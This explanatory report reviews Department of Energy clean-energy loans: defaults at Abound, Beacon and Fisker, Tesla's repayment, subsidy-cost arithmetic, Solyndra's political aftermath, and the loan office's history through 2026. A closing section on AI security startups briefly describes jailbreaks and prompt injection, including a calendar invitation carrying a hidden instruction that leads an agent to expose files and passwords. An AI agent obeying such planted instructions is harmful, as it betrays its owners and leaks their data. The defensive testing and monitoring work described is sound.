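In January 2011 DOE learned that the power shortfall was as much as 15 percent. Abound's second-largest customer had returned $2.2 million worth of panels the month before and canceled other orders. Some panels could also spark or catch fire. DOE suspended payments in February and March while it investigated.

DOE's advisers then disagreed. An independent engineer thought Abound could fix the panels and that payments should continue. DOE's own solar expert recommended holding off on further payments and wanted several months of testing before the company expanded much further. DOE resumed payments in April without settling the disagreement or checking that the repairs worked. Panel prices fell by almost 40 percent in 2011, and from January to September Abound made about 22 percent more panels than it shipped. In September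 it missed its construction and financial targets, and DOE stopped the payments.

The auditors also criticized DOE's monitoring. The contractor responsible for the Abound loan had never managed loans before, yet he oversaw a portfolio of more than $2 billion. He had not completed credit reports on his loans because he found it "a very difficult exercise". DOE denied that its supervision had been weak but generally accepted the auditors' recommendations.

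Despite this poor supervision, the loan's terms limited the loss. Abound had to meet technical and financial targets before it could draw money for each new stage, so it drew only about $70 million of the $400 million. DOE acted a little more like a venture investor here than it had with Solyndra, which drew nearly all of its loan.

### Beacon Power and Fisker

Beacon Power stored electricity in flywheels, heavy rotors that speed up to absorb power and slow down to release it. Its plant in Stephentown, New York, helped the grid balance supply and demand from second to second. DOE guaranteed a $43 million loan, and Beacon drew $39 million. The plant worked, but it earned too little to support the company, which could not raise more money from investors and went bankrupt in October 2011.

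Rockland Capital, a private equity firm, bought the plant in 2012. DOE restructured the loan, and payments had resumed by November 2014. GAO did not publish a loss for Beacon, but its totals imply one of about $26 million, or two thirds of what Beacon had drawn. DOE expected the three defaulted guarantees to cost $617 million, of which Solyndra and Abound accounted for $591 million. Those two companies had drawn $596 million between them, which suggests that DOE expected to recover almost nothing from them.

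Fisker sold the Karma, a luxury plug-in hybrid that a contractor assembled in Finland. In 2009 DOE approved a $529 million loan to Fisker, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Energy Department bet on Fisker Automotive ends in bankruptcy* (2013). Most of the money was for a second car that Fisker planned to build in the United States. The Hill's *Energy Dept. loses $139M in Fisker auto loan default* reports that this plan "did not get off the ground". DOE froze the loan in 2011, after Fisker had received $192 million and missed several targets. The Karma also had battery faults, and its battery supplier, A123 Systems, went bankrupt in October 2012.

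DOE recovered $28 million from Fisker, then sold the debt to Hybrid Technology, an investment company, for $25 million in November 2013. *Energy loses $139M on loan* (Daly, 2013) reported that this left a loss of $139 million. DOE may have sold the debt too cheaply. Three months later, the Chinese car parts maker Wanxiang bid $149.2 million for Fisker's assets at an auction, but DOE had no claim to the money, according to the trade article *Why the $142M Fisker sale won't help DOE loan*.

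*DOE Loses $139M On Loan To Electric Car Maker* quotes a DOE spokesman as saying that the department had protected nearly three quarters of its original commitment to Fisker. This is true, but Fisker never received most of the protected money. DOE lost 72 percent of the $192 million that Fisker did receive.

### Tesla

In January 2010, DOE agreed to lend Tesla $465 million, which helped pay for production of the Model S sedan. Tesla had drawn all of it by August 2012. On May 22, 2013, it paid $451.8 million to clear the remaining debt, nine years ahead of the original schedule. This included a $10.8 million penalty for paying early. Tesla raised the money by selling more than $1 billion of new shares and convertible notes (debt that its holders can exchange for shares), according to its *Form 10-Q* (2013).

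DOE had also received a warrant to buy 3,090,111 Tesla shares at $7.54 each, which expired when Tesla repaid the loan. Quartz's *Tesla's loan payback deprives US of stock options worth $270 million* calculated that DOE would have made about $248 million if it could have bought the shares and sold them that day. But the warrant would not have taken effect until 2018.

Quartz reports that the government agreed in March 2013 to give up the warrant if Tesla repaid early. Tesla had valued the warrant at only $10.7 million at the end of 2012, which suggests the company already thought DOE would probably never use it. The warrant was a poor way to share in Tesla's success, because if the company did well, it could borrow elsewhere and repay before 2018. DOE would keep the right to buy shares if Tesla did badly, but the shares would then be worth little.

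| Company | Loan approved | Amount drawn | Outcome | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abound Solar | $400 million | About $70 million | Bankrupt in 2012 | Almost all of it |
| Beacon Power | $43 million | $39 million | Bankrupt in 2011, then resumed payments under a new owner | About $26 million |
| Fisker | $529 million | $192 million | Bankrupt in 2013 | $139 million |
| Tesla | $465 million | $465 million | Repaid in 2013 | None |

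Fisker and Tesla looked fairly similar when they applied for their loans. Both were young Californian companies that made expensive electric cars and had well-connected investors. DOE earned about $12 million in interest from Tesla, or almost $23 million with the penalty, according to Slate's *Actually, the U.S. Government's Investment in Tesla Was a Disaster* (2013). Even if the government could borrow without paying interest, it would have needed about six loans like Tesla's to make up for its loss on Fisker.

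### Factories and power plants

By November 2014, none of the 21 projects with long-term contracts to sell their electricity or other services had defaulted. Most of these contracts ran for 20 or 25 years. The nine projects without such contracts were the three solar panel factories, Beacon's storage plant and the five car projects. One of the solar factories never drew any of its loan. Five of the other eight borrowers defaulted, while Ford, Nissan and Tesla did not.

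Falling panel prices ruined Solyndra and Abound by reducing their income from selling panels. A contract to sell electricity at a fixed price protects a solar farm from this risk. The farm gains from cheaper panels if it hasn't bought its own yet.

The contracts don't fully explain the plants' success, however. Utilities prefer to sign with projects they expect to work, and many of the plants used proven technology. DOE's own credit ratings also gave some warning of the defaults. Three of the five defaulted projects started with ratings of CCC+, one with B and one with B+, all far below investment grade (the level lenders consider fairly safe). In an example from GAO, a loan rated CCC may have a 60 percent chance of defaulting by the tenth year of a 25-year term, compared with 11 percent for one rated BB+.

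One of the 21 projects, Crescent Dunes, later failed. The Nevada solar plant, which stored heat in molten salt, received a $737 million federal loan in 2011. It had a 25-year contract with the state's largest electric utility but did not supply power reliably, and in October 2019 the utility gave notice that it was ending the contract. The plant's owner filed for bankruptcy in July 2020, owing DOE about $430 million, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Becoming Obsolete*. E&E News' *DOE touts deal to recoup $200M from failed solar project* reported that DOE would get back $200 million.

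The remaining $230 million probably explains most of the rise in the Department of Energy's recorded losses, which the department had put at $0.80 billion in late 2016. A promise to buy electricity removes the risk that customers will not want it, but not the risk that the plant will not work. The owner of Crescent Dunes filed for bankruptcy again in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Crescent Dunes Green Energy Plant Owner Nets Bankruptcy Funding*, 2026).

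### Calculating the credit subsidy cost

Suppose that DOE makes ten loans of $100 million. Each has a 20 percent chance of default, and DOE expects to recover half of any loan that fails. If the interest rate only covers the government's own cost of borrowing, the credit subsidy cost is the expected loss:

10 × $100 million × 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = $100 million.

This is 10 percent of the $1 billion lent. If Congress does not provide the money, each borrower has to pay $10 million at closing.

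DOE could charge more interest instead. On average eight of the ten borrowers will repay, so each of them must pay $12.5 million more than the government's borrowing cost. If the loans last ten years and borrowers repay the principal at the end, that adds 1.25 percentage points to the annual interest rate. The increase is closer to 1.5 points if the defaults come at the start and DOE discounts later payments at 3 percent.

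DOE could also cover the portfolio's loss with a share of the profits. If shareholders gain $50 million on each of the eight surviving companies, DOE needs a quarter of those gains. If one company becomes worth $5 billion, a 2 percent stake in it is enough. DOE would then depend on having at least one great success, as a venture fund does.

The $100 million is an average, so losses can be much higher even if the estimate is right. If defaults are independent, there is about a one in eight chance that four or more loans will fail and cost at least $200 million. But defaults may not be independent. If all ten companies make solar panels, one fall in panel prices can bankrupt most of them.

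The credit subsidy cost depends as much on the assumed recovery as on the chance of default. Before closing the Abound loan, DOE cut the share it expected to recover after a default from 38 percent to 8.3 percent, which raised the credit subsidy cost from $71 million to $96 million. The board that had recommended the loan was not told, and the Inspector General thought it should have been. By the simple formula above, the two estimates imply that DOE put Abound's chance of default between 26 and 29 percent.

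### Why market estimates are higher

The 1990 law on federal credit requires agencies to discount expected payments at the interest rates the Treasury pays. Private investors would use a higher rate because they want extra return for taking risk. Suppose the ten loans charge 3 percent, the same rate the Treasury pays, and come due all at once in ten years. The borrowers will then owe $1.34 billion. If DOE expects to lose 10 percent of this, it expects to collect $1.21 billion.

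| Discount rate | What the payments are worth today | Cost of lending $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3%, the government's rate | $900 million | $100 million |
| 5%, a private investor's rate | $743 million | $257 million |

Both rows assume the same defaults. The extra $157 million is what an investor would charge for bearing the risk, especially the risk that many borrowers will fail together in a recession. Taxpayers bear the same risk as a private investor would, and they too are worse off in a recession, although supporters of the official method point out that the government does borrow at 3 percent. The official figure is useful for predicting the average effect on the budget, but the market figure better measures how much help the borrowers received.

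At the end of 2012 Tesla owed DOE $452.3 million but estimated in its accounts that the debt's market value was $366.9 million, 19 percent less. A private investor would have paid only that much for the debt because its interest rate was low for such a risky company. Tesla repaid the whole loan five months later, but the estimate could still have been reasonable, since it had to allow for the chance that Tesla would end up like Fisker.

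### How accurate DOE's estimates were

GAO compared the money DOE had originally set aside for the loans with its estimate of their lifetime cost in November 2014:

| Type of project | Originally set aside | Estimated cost in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar, wind and geothermal plants | $1,315 million | $1,244 million |
| Solar panel factories | $58 million | $591 million |
| Other Section 1705 projects | $25 million | $40 million |
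| Nuclear plant | Nothing | Gain of $68 million |
| Car manufacturing | $3,163 million | $404 million |
| Total | $4,561 million | $2,211 million |

The total cost was less than half the allowance, so by this test the portfolio did better than DOE had expected. But almost all of the improvement came from the vehicle program, and GAO attributes most of that to one borrower whose credit rating had risen sharply. That borrower was almost certainly Ford, whose $5.9 billion loan was more than twice the size of the other four vehicle loans combined. DOE had been far too pessimistic about Ford, but solar factories cost it ten times as much as it had allowed.

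Defaults accounted for $807 million of the estimated cost. GAO calculated that this was 17.7 percent of the money set aside for all the loans, and 44 percent for Section 1705 alone. The Department of Energy's *LPO Financial Performance* (2014) gave a lower figure, with losses at less than 10 percent of the amount Congress had provided to cover them. DOE seems to have based its percentage on the full $10 billion or so that Congress had appropriated, including money for loans it never made.

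None of these estimates include the cost of running the programs, which was about $312 million from 2008 to 2014. Fees from applicants and borrowers covered about $196 million of that cost.

### Judging the loans as a portfolio

DOE has long argued for judging its loans as a group. *In a Plus for Electrics, Tesla Repays a Big Federal Loan Early* (Eavis, 2013) reported that after Tesla's repayment, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz pointed to the results of the department's "more than 30 loans". The loan office repeated the argument in Breaking Energy's *Energy Department's Loan Portfolio Continues Strong Performance While Deploying Innovation* (2014). The economists Dani Rodrik and Mariana Mazzucato make a similar case for public investment in new technology. They expect some investments to fail and think the overall results matter more than any one bankruptcy.

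A single default proves little. So does a low loss rate, because a lender can lower it by making safe loans. If DOE lends $1 billion to risky factories and loses $200 million, its loss rate is 20 percent. If it then lends $9 billion to large utilities that all repay, the rate falls to 2 percent, even though the factories have done no better. The utilities might have borrowed the $9 billion from a bank without DOE.

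Investment-grade borrowers, who can usually get private loans, owed 78 percent of the outstanding balance in the Department of Energy's loan portfolio in 2018, according to the department's *FY 2018 LPO Annual Portfolio Status Report*. The policy analyst Nicolas Loris argued in *New Report* (2015) that, besides the $2.21 billion on the government's books, the loans had "unseen costs" for the economy. One such cost would be the investments that go unfunded when the government steers money toward companies it favors.

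But a borrower that was safe in 2018 may not have been safe when it applied. A solar plant is much less risky once it is built and selling power. DOE had originally set aside an average of 12.5 percent for solar power plants and 39 percent for the vehicle loans, so it did not regard them as safe then. It made most of these loans between 2009 and 2011, when banks were still recovering from the financial crisis. Some of the plants probably could not have borrowed as much, or as cheaply, without DOE.

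The loss rate cannot show how many. That would require comparing the funded projects with similar ones that narrowly missed getting a loan, as Howell did for research grants. The figures do support a more limited defense, that the program was affordable. They are much less favorable to lending for factories that make new products, which private lenders were least willing to finance. Apart from Tesla, every startup that drew a loan for this purpose defaulted.

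### A public share of the gains

Mazzucato also argues that a government that takes a venture investor's risks should get some of the rewards. Dollars & Sense's *The Monster That Government Made* summarizes her criticism of the Tesla loan, that the government would have received shares if Tesla had failed to repay, when it should have received them if Tesla succeeded. The warrant was in fact a right to buy shares, but the criticism of its design still holds. The German carmaker Daimler bought a stake in Tesla for $50 million in 2009 and sold it for $780 million in 2014. DOE lent Tesla nine times as much as Daimler invested and earned about $23 million.

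Slate argued that DOE could have demanded far more from Tesla. Elon Musk had received 11 percent of the company for a $38 million loan the year before, and a stake of that size was worth $1.4 billion in May 2013. Tesla had no other source of money nearly as cheap as DOE.

The comparison with Daimler and Musk relies on hindsight. DOE would have wanted similar stakes in Solyndra, Abound, Beacon and Fisker, and those stakes would have been worthless. Asking for stakes might also have driven away the best applicants, because companies with other ways to raise money would be more reluctant than desperate ones to give the government a share of their profits. But DOE was charging less interest than a private lender would have, so these are reasons to ask for a small share rather than none.

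Tesla's case also shows that such a right has to survive repayment of the loan. Tesla's shares closed at $332.80 at the end of 2018, soon after the original warrant would have taken effect. If the warrant had survived, DOE could then have made about $1 billion on its 3.09 million shares, roughly what it has lost on all its loans since 2009.

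## How Solyndra changed federal energy lending, 2011 to 2026

Solyndra caused about half of DOE's losses on its energy loans and is still the failure many people point to, as ClearPath observes. This is partly because the loss was so large and partly because the circumstances made the loan easy to attack politically. Solyndra received the program's first guarantee, and President Obama had visited its factory. George Kaiser, whose family foundation backed Solyndra's largest shareholder, had raised money for Obama's campaign.

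Solyndra also failed 14 months before a presidential election, when a Republican-led House committee was already investigating the company. *The Solyndra Investigation*, by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, lists six hearings in 2011, four of them within eleven weeks of the bankruptcy. The committee voted in July to subpoena the White House budget office and in November to subpoena the offices of the president and vice president.

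### What investigators found about favoritism

*Why Republicans love to hate Solyndra* (pv magazine, 2012) states that the committee majority's August 2012 report identified no illegal favors. It also states that the report found no unlawful steps, but the majority concluded that the 2011 restructuring broke the law.

The clearest evidence of political calculation concerns the timing of Solyndra's layoffs. In October 2010 an adviser to Argonaut, the investment firm of Kaiser's foundation, wrote that DOE had pushed hard for Solyndra to delay announcing them until November 3, the day after the midterm elections. House investigators released the email a year later. It suggests that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment, but it does not show that Kaiser's fundraising won Solyndra the loan.

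The official findings came too late for the 2012 election. In September 2012 the committee's chairman, Fred Upton, told the House that a criminal investigation was still active, according to Congressional Record's *No More Solyndras Act* (2012). In August 2015 DOE's Inspector General published the report that put most of the blame on Solyndra.

### The 2012 campaign and the "No More Solyndras" bill

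Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, held a press conference outside Solyndra's closed headquarters in May 2012. In a debate that October, he named Solyndra, Fisker, Tesla and the battery maker Ener1 as examples of Obama's bad bets. Tesla repaid its loan seven months later.

Republicans in Congress made similar attacks. In *Ellmers Praises Passage of No More Solyndras Act*, Renee Ellmers of North Carolina called Solyndra one of the clearest examples of "political cronyism". Bill Flores of Texas, in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *House Passes No More Solyndras Act*, accused Obama of squandering billions on failures such as Solyndra, Beacon Power and Ener1. Solyndra and Beacon had together drawn $566 million in loans, and Ener1 had received a grant.

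Upton had introduced the bill in July 2012. It would have stopped DOE from guaranteeing loans for applications submitted after December 31, 2011. For earlier applications, DOE would have had to wait for a Treasury review, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > House > Vote 1526*. The House passed the bill 245 to 161 on September 14. Republicans voted 223 to 4 for it and Democrats 157 to 22 against it, as ProPublica's *House Vote 584* shows. The Senate, where Democrats had a majority, sent it to committee five days later, and *Bill Summary & Status* records no further action.

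The bill would probably have changed little for the next decade. Section 1705, which had paid for Solyndra's guarantee, had already expired, and the bill did not cover loans to carmakers. The only project to receive a new guarantee between 2012 and 2021 was the Vogtle nuclear plant, which had applied long before the cutoff and would have needed only the Treasury review.

### Herbert Allison's review

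In November 2011 Obama's chief of staff gave Herbert Allison, a former Treasury official, 60 days to conduct an independent review that would value DOE's loans and recommend better ways of managing them. Allison told a Senate committee that the review covered 30 loans and guarantees worth $23.8 billion (Allison, 2012, *Testimony of Herbert M. Allison on the Independent Consultant's Review*). It left out Solyndra and Beacon and did not investigate past decisions.

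Allison's estimate of the expected credit losses was slightly lower than DOE's own:

| Group | Amount committed | Allison's estimate | DOE's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 projects with contracts to sell to utilities | $14.4 billion | $1,696 million | $1,551 million |
| 8 projects without such contracts | $2.0 billion | $820 million | $640 million |
| Ford and Nissan | $7.4 billion | $166 million | $753 million |
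| Total | $23.8 billion | $2,682 million | $2,944 million |

Allison found less total risk in the portfolio than DOE had, as a White House spokesman said in The Hill's *Post-Solyndra report calls for better Energy loan program, cuts risk estimate*. The total was lower only because Allison thought Ford much safer than DOE did. Allison's risk estimates for the 28 energy projects and young companies add up to 15 percent more than DOE's. Allison also estimated that private investors would have paid $5.0 billion to $6.8 billion less than face value for the whole portfolio.

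By February 2026 DOE had lost about $500 million on all its loans other than Solyndra's, less than a fifth of what Allison expected for the 30 deals alone. One reason losses were lower is that DOE had paid out only about a third of the money when Allison reviewed the loans. He pointed out that losses would fall if DOE refused further payments to projects that missed their targets, as it did with Fisker and Abound.

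### What DOE changed

Allison's main recommendation was a risk management department outside the loan office. Allison also recommended an advisory board with private experts, an early warning system, and clear rules for cutting off a borrower's money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, welcomed many of these ideas in its *White House Loan Guarantee Review* but wanted the program to end.

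By May 2014, DOE had completed four of the twelve recommendations and started on the other eight, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of Recommendations from the January 2012 Independent Consultant's Review* (2014), although DOE counted six as complete. DOE created a risk division and hired an experienced manager to run it, but kept the division inside the loan office. Officials said other federal lenders did the same, and the auditors confirmed this with two of them.

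Some of the remaining gaps resembled problems with the failed loans. DOE's draft manual still did not make clear which waivers of loan conditions were routine, an issue Republicans had raised about Solyndra. DOE also had no formal procedure for settling professional disagreements between its divisions. It had resumed payments to Abound while its engineers still disagreed about the panels.

More than a decade later, GAO found that the loan office's instructions for reviewing applications were sometimes outdated, contradictory or inconsistent with the law. The office had not checked the instructions comprehensively because its managers had not considered application reviews high-risk. DOE accepted three of GAO's four recommendations but rejected the fourth, which was to check again, when making a conditional commitment, that a project is still innovative enough to qualify.

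### New loans after 2011

The Department of Energy publishes a timeline of the loan office's work up to March 2025. The last two rows of the table come from later announcements.

| Period | Projects with new loans or guarantees | Borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2013 | 0 | None |
| 2014 | 1 | Vogtle |
| 2015 | 1 | Vogtle |
| 2016–2018 | 0 | None |
| 2019 | 1 | Vogtle |
| 2020–2021 | 0 | None |
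| 2022 | 2 | A hydrogen storage plant and a maker of battery materials |
| 2023 | 1 | The solar company Sunnova |
| 2024 | 12 | Mostly battery, solar and fuel companies |
| January 2025 | 6 | Including the carmaker Rivian and a Californian utility |
| October to December 2025 | 3 | A utility, a nuclear plant and a fertilizer plant |
| January to mid-November 2026 | At least 7 | Mostly utilities |

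The timeline leaves out some deals, including large loans for the battery factories of Ultium Cells in 2022 and BlueOval SK in 2024. It lists 21 completed deals under President Biden, while Latitude Media's *On its last day, LPO finalizes more than $16 billion in loans* counts 25.

Department of Energy (DOE) lending clearly stalled before 2022. The total DOE had committed fell slightly, from $24.1 billion in fiscal year 2011 to $23.5 billion in 2013, according to the department's *FY2019 Annual Portfolio Status Report*. The total had risen to only $32.1 billion by 2021, according to the department's *LPO Annual Portfolio Status Report* (2022). Without the $12 billion in guarantees for Vogtle, it would have shrunk.

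### Did Solyndra cause the gap?

The simplest explanation for why DOE stopped issuing loan guarantees under Section 1705 is that its legal authority to do so ended on September 30, 2011, less than a month after Solyndra went bankrupt. The bankruptcy itself did not stop DOE from lending. DOE finalized 13 guarantees that September, including one for 1366 Technologies, another solar manufacturer.

But the deadline does not fully explain why lending stopped, because it did not apply to DOE's other programs. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2013) reported that DOE had made no loan, guarantee or conditional commitment since September 2011. About $51 billion of its lending authority remained, with no expiry date.

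Much of this authority was hard to use. Of the $34 billion under Section 1703, $18.5 billion was for nuclear power plants. Renewable energy and efficiency projects had $170 million for the credit subsidy cost. DOE assumed an average cost of 20 percent, so the money would support

$170 million ÷ 0.20 = $850 million of loans.

Other applicants would have to pay the cost themselves, and DOE did not tell them the final amount until the end of the process. DOE had not closed any Section 1703 guarantees before Solyndra failed either.

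The vehicle program is a better test of Solyndra's effect, because it still had $16.6 billion to lend and $4.2 billion for the credit subsidy cost. It made five loans between September 2009 and March 2011, then none until 2022. Neither the end of Section 1705 nor a lack of subsidy money can explain that gap. But the March 2011 loan came six months before Solyndra's bankruptcy. DOE said the seven remaining applicants had too little money of their own or technology that was not ready. Healthy carmakers also needed federal loans less as banks recovered from the financial crisis.

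The evidence that DOE became more cautious comes mainly from applicants. GAO interviewed nine applicants for loan guarantees and five carmakers and other companies eligible for vehicle loans. Some of the guarantee applicants thought Solyndra had made DOE slower to close deals. Most of the companies eligible for vehicle loans believed that bad publicity had made DOE avoid risk or made companies wary of government support. WTOP's *Much of Obama clean energy aid to go unspent, negative publicity blamed* (2013) reports that a GAO director repeated the point to Congress that April.

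These groups were small, and an applicant waiting for a loan has a reason to call the lender timid. They also complained about long reviews and heavy paperwork, both of which predated Solyndra. DOE officials blamed the vehicle program's unused money on its eligibility rules.

DOE tried to lend again, inviting applications in 2013 and 2014 for $24.5 billion of loan guarantees for fossil fuel, renewable and nuclear projects. It made conditional commitments to the Cape Wind offshore wind farm, the aluminum company Alcoa and a methanol plant in Louisiana, but none became a loan. The Energy Futures Initiative (2019) put the unused authority at about $39 billion. By that year the first Trump administration had asked Congress to abolish the programs, so Solyndra was no longer the main obstacle.

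Lending stopped when it did because Section 1705 expired. Solyndra probably slowed the restart, but there is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

### The revival under Biden

Jigar Shah, the founder of SunEdison, took over the loan office in March 2021. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gave the office $11.7 billion and a new program, Section 1706, with $250 billion of lending authority. Section 1706 was meant for rebuilding or replacing existing energy facilities, and its projects did not have to use new technology. The act and a 2021 infrastructure law together raised the office's total lending authority to more than $400 billion. The office grew from 104 employees in 2020 to 412 in 2024.

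Lending grew much more slowly. By September 30, 2024, the office had made one loan under Section 1706, for about $1.4 billion, according to GAO. Most of the rest came in a rush after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. In *Letter from Leadership*, Greg Beard (2026), Trump's appointee as head of the office, counts $104 billion of loans and commitments under Biden, including $85 billion between the election and Trump's inauguration. Beard uses the figure to criticize the previous administration, but DOE's own timeline shows the same rush, which resembles the one before the September 2011 deadline.

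Two of the new borrowers soon failed. Li-Cycle, a battery recycling company, signed a $475 million loan in November 2024 and sought creditor protection in May 2025, before meeting the conditions to draw any of the money. Sunnova, which installs rooftop solar panels, filed for bankruptcy the next month. DOE had guaranteed part of the lending to Sunnova's household customers, so repayment depended mainly on those households rather than on the company.

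Neither Li-Cycle's failure nor Sunnova's had led to a large recorded loss by February 2026, and both drew far less attention than Solyndra's. Li-Cycle had no public money at stake, and Sunnova was one of dozens of borrowers.

### The loan office in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration kept the loan office but renamed it the Office of Energy Dominance Financing and changed what it finances. A tax and spending law of July 2025 turned Section 1706 into the Energy Dominance Financing Program and extended its deadline from September 2026 to September 2028. The program can now also finance projects that make electricity supply more reliable, according to DOE's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*. The office still runs Section 1703, the vehicle program and a program for Native American tribes.

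DOE said in January 2026 that it was canceling or revising $83.6 billion of the loans and commitments made under Biden, including $29.9 billion that it was canceling outright. Nearly $5 billion of the canceled amount was for Grain Belt Express, a power line meant to carry renewable electricity from Kansas to the Midwest. Latitude Media's *DOE's behemoth loan deal shields ratepayers from data center costs* (2026) reported that federal courts were still considering whether such cancellations were legal. Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes $1.6 billion loan from gutted clean energy office* reported that DOE's loan office lost roughly half its staff in 2025.

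Some of the loans that followed had started under Biden. DOE made a conditional commitment to Wabash Valley Resources, an Indiana fertilizer company, in 2024. It closed the $1.5 billion guarantee in October 2025, after the company switched its plans to coal from a nearby mine, according to Latitude Media's *DOE's second energy dominance loan was reworked to embrace coal*.

In February 2026 DOE lent $26.5 billion to two subsidiaries of Southern Company, a utility group in Georgia and Alabama (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History*, 2026). This was about two thirds of the roughly $39 billion in completed loans that DOE announced between January and mid-November. Other borrowers included the utilities AEP Texas and Alliant Energy, and NextEra Energy, which is restarting a nuclear plant in Iowa. In November DOE lent Arena Energy $480 million to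 modernize 22 offshore platforms. This was DOE's first completed loan for domestic oil and gas production (Schuler, *U.S. Closes First Oil and Gas Production Loan*, 2026).

By the end of February 2026 the office had issued $124.7 billion in loans and guarantees since its creation and paid out $50.9 billion. At least six more loans, worth about $13 billion, had closed by mid-November. The EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE's Loan Authority* (2026) calculates that $147 billion of the $250 billion remained available.

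The credit subsidy cost makes it hard for DOE to lend $147 billion to risky companies. The 2025 law provided $1 billion to cover this cost. The first 30 guarantees had an average subsidy cost of 12.5 percent, and at that rate $1 billion would support only $8 billion of loans. To support $147 billion, the average would have to be below 0.7 percent. DOE must therefore lend mainly to very safe borrowers or make the others pay the subsidy cost themselves, as it did under Section 1703 before 2011. A regulated utility, which can usually recover its costs from its customers, fits these terms much better than a startup with a new factory.

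### Political risk before and after a loan

Suppose a $500 million loan has a 10 percent chance of being lost completely. If the project succeeds, the public gains $100 million in benefits such as cleaner air and cheaper technology. The expected gain is

0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $500 million = $40 million.

The loan is worth making, but an official who would take the blame for a default and get little credit for the benefits has good reason to refuse it.

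Once the government has lent the money, the same official has a reason to be too generous, because letting a weak borrower fail causes an immediate scandal that a rescue would postpone and might prevent. DOE's decision to restructure Solyndra's loan fits this pattern, although DOE also had a financial argument for it. The reported pressure to delay the layoffs is harder to explain as an attempt to protect taxpayers' money.

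A 2014 audit offers a reason to separate the people who monitor loans from those who want them to succeed. The Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General found that the head of the division managing existing loans sat on the committee that assessed their risks and could also reject its recommendations. The auditors found no harm from this, and DOE removed the official from the committee.

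The benefits of successful loans are harder to see and measure. In 2011 DOE guaranteed loans for the first five American photovoltaic solar plants larger than 100 megawatts. By October 2016 developers had financed another 45 without guarantees, according to DOE. The early loans may have given banks confidence in large solar plants, but panels also became much cheaper in those years, and many of the 45 would probably have gone ahead anyway. Even if DOE deserves much of the credit, the gains went to developers and electricity customers who may never have heard of the program.

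*Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs* (Dean and Urecki) proposes that DOE judge risk across its whole portfolio instead of loan by loan. That would give officials a better defense when one borrower fails, but it would not protect borrowers from a change of government. In 2012 almost every House Republican voted to close the loan guarantee program to new applicants, and in 2025 a Republican Congress extended the program's largest part and opened it to more fossil fuel projects. A company planning a factory around a federal loan has to consider whether the next administration will still support it.

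## AI security startups and the companies that buy them

Startups that protect AI systems have found many established companies that wanted to buy them, while most cleantech startups never found one. On December 3, 2026, the network software company F5 agreed to buy one AI security startup, Zenity, for about $700 million (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). Zenity is five years old and sells software that controls AI agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and then carries it out itself, for example by opening files or sending messages.

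### What the companies sell

Some startups test AI systems by attacking them. Dreadnode's software tries more than 100 known attack methods on a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity, as Otto (2026) describes in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*. The methods include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. CalypsoAI, which F5 bought in 2025, tests systems with more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month.

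Other products, like Lakera's, filter a model's inputs and outputs. Fiddler uses its own small AI models to block malicious prompts and harmful output, adding less than 80 milliseconds to each request, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*.

A filter has to be extremely accurate to be useful. Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are attacks, and that a filter catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. It stops 99 attacks but also blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

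1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

Agents create a further problem because they can do harm using only the access their owners gave them. F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, gives the example of an attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent reads the invitation, follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords. The agent has permission to take each step, so a system that checks only permissions would not stop it.

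Zenity's software therefore tries to work out what each agent is supposed to do. It lists the agents in a company's network, the tools they can use and the data they handle, according to Deutscher's *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (2026). It would flag an agent that can change a database it only needs to read. Administrators describe forbidden behavior in ordinary language, and the software turns the description into rules. It checks every action against those rules, and blocks the action or shuts down the agent if the breach is serious.

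### Customers and the rise in attacks

AI security startups sell mostly to large companies. Zenity sells to banks, drug makers, energy companies and other highly regulated businesses, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Zenity raises $125m* (2026). These companies want to use AI agents without leaking data, and need records to show regulators. CalypsoAI advertised its audit logs as a way to comply with European privacy and AI law.

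Sellers also point to the growing number of attackers who use AI. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that AI agents had enabled many more people to carry out advanced attacks (Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). Kurtz sells defenses against such attacks, but observers with less to gain agree that they have increased. CyberScoop wrote the same month that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September. The agency added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

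The rise in attacks is better evidence of demand for general security than for AI security. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into an ordinary company network does not give that company a reason to buy protection for its own agents. The attacks probably help these startups mainly by making executives more willing to spend on security.

Companies' own use of agents seems to matter more to demand for AI security than the autumn attacks do. By August 2026 Zenity's revenue had tripled in each of the previous two years and was on course to triple again, so most of its growth came before the attacks. This demand also depends less on politics than demand for clean energy did, because a company that loses its data bears much of the cost itself.

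### Acquisitions from 2024 to 2026

| Startup | Buyer | Year | Raised before the sale | Price | Approximate age at sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | No figure | No figure | 5 years |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | No figure | $700 million* | 3 years |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | No figure | No figure | 4 years |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | More than $40 million | $180 million | 7 years |
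| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 2026 | More than $23 million | Not disclosed | 2 years |
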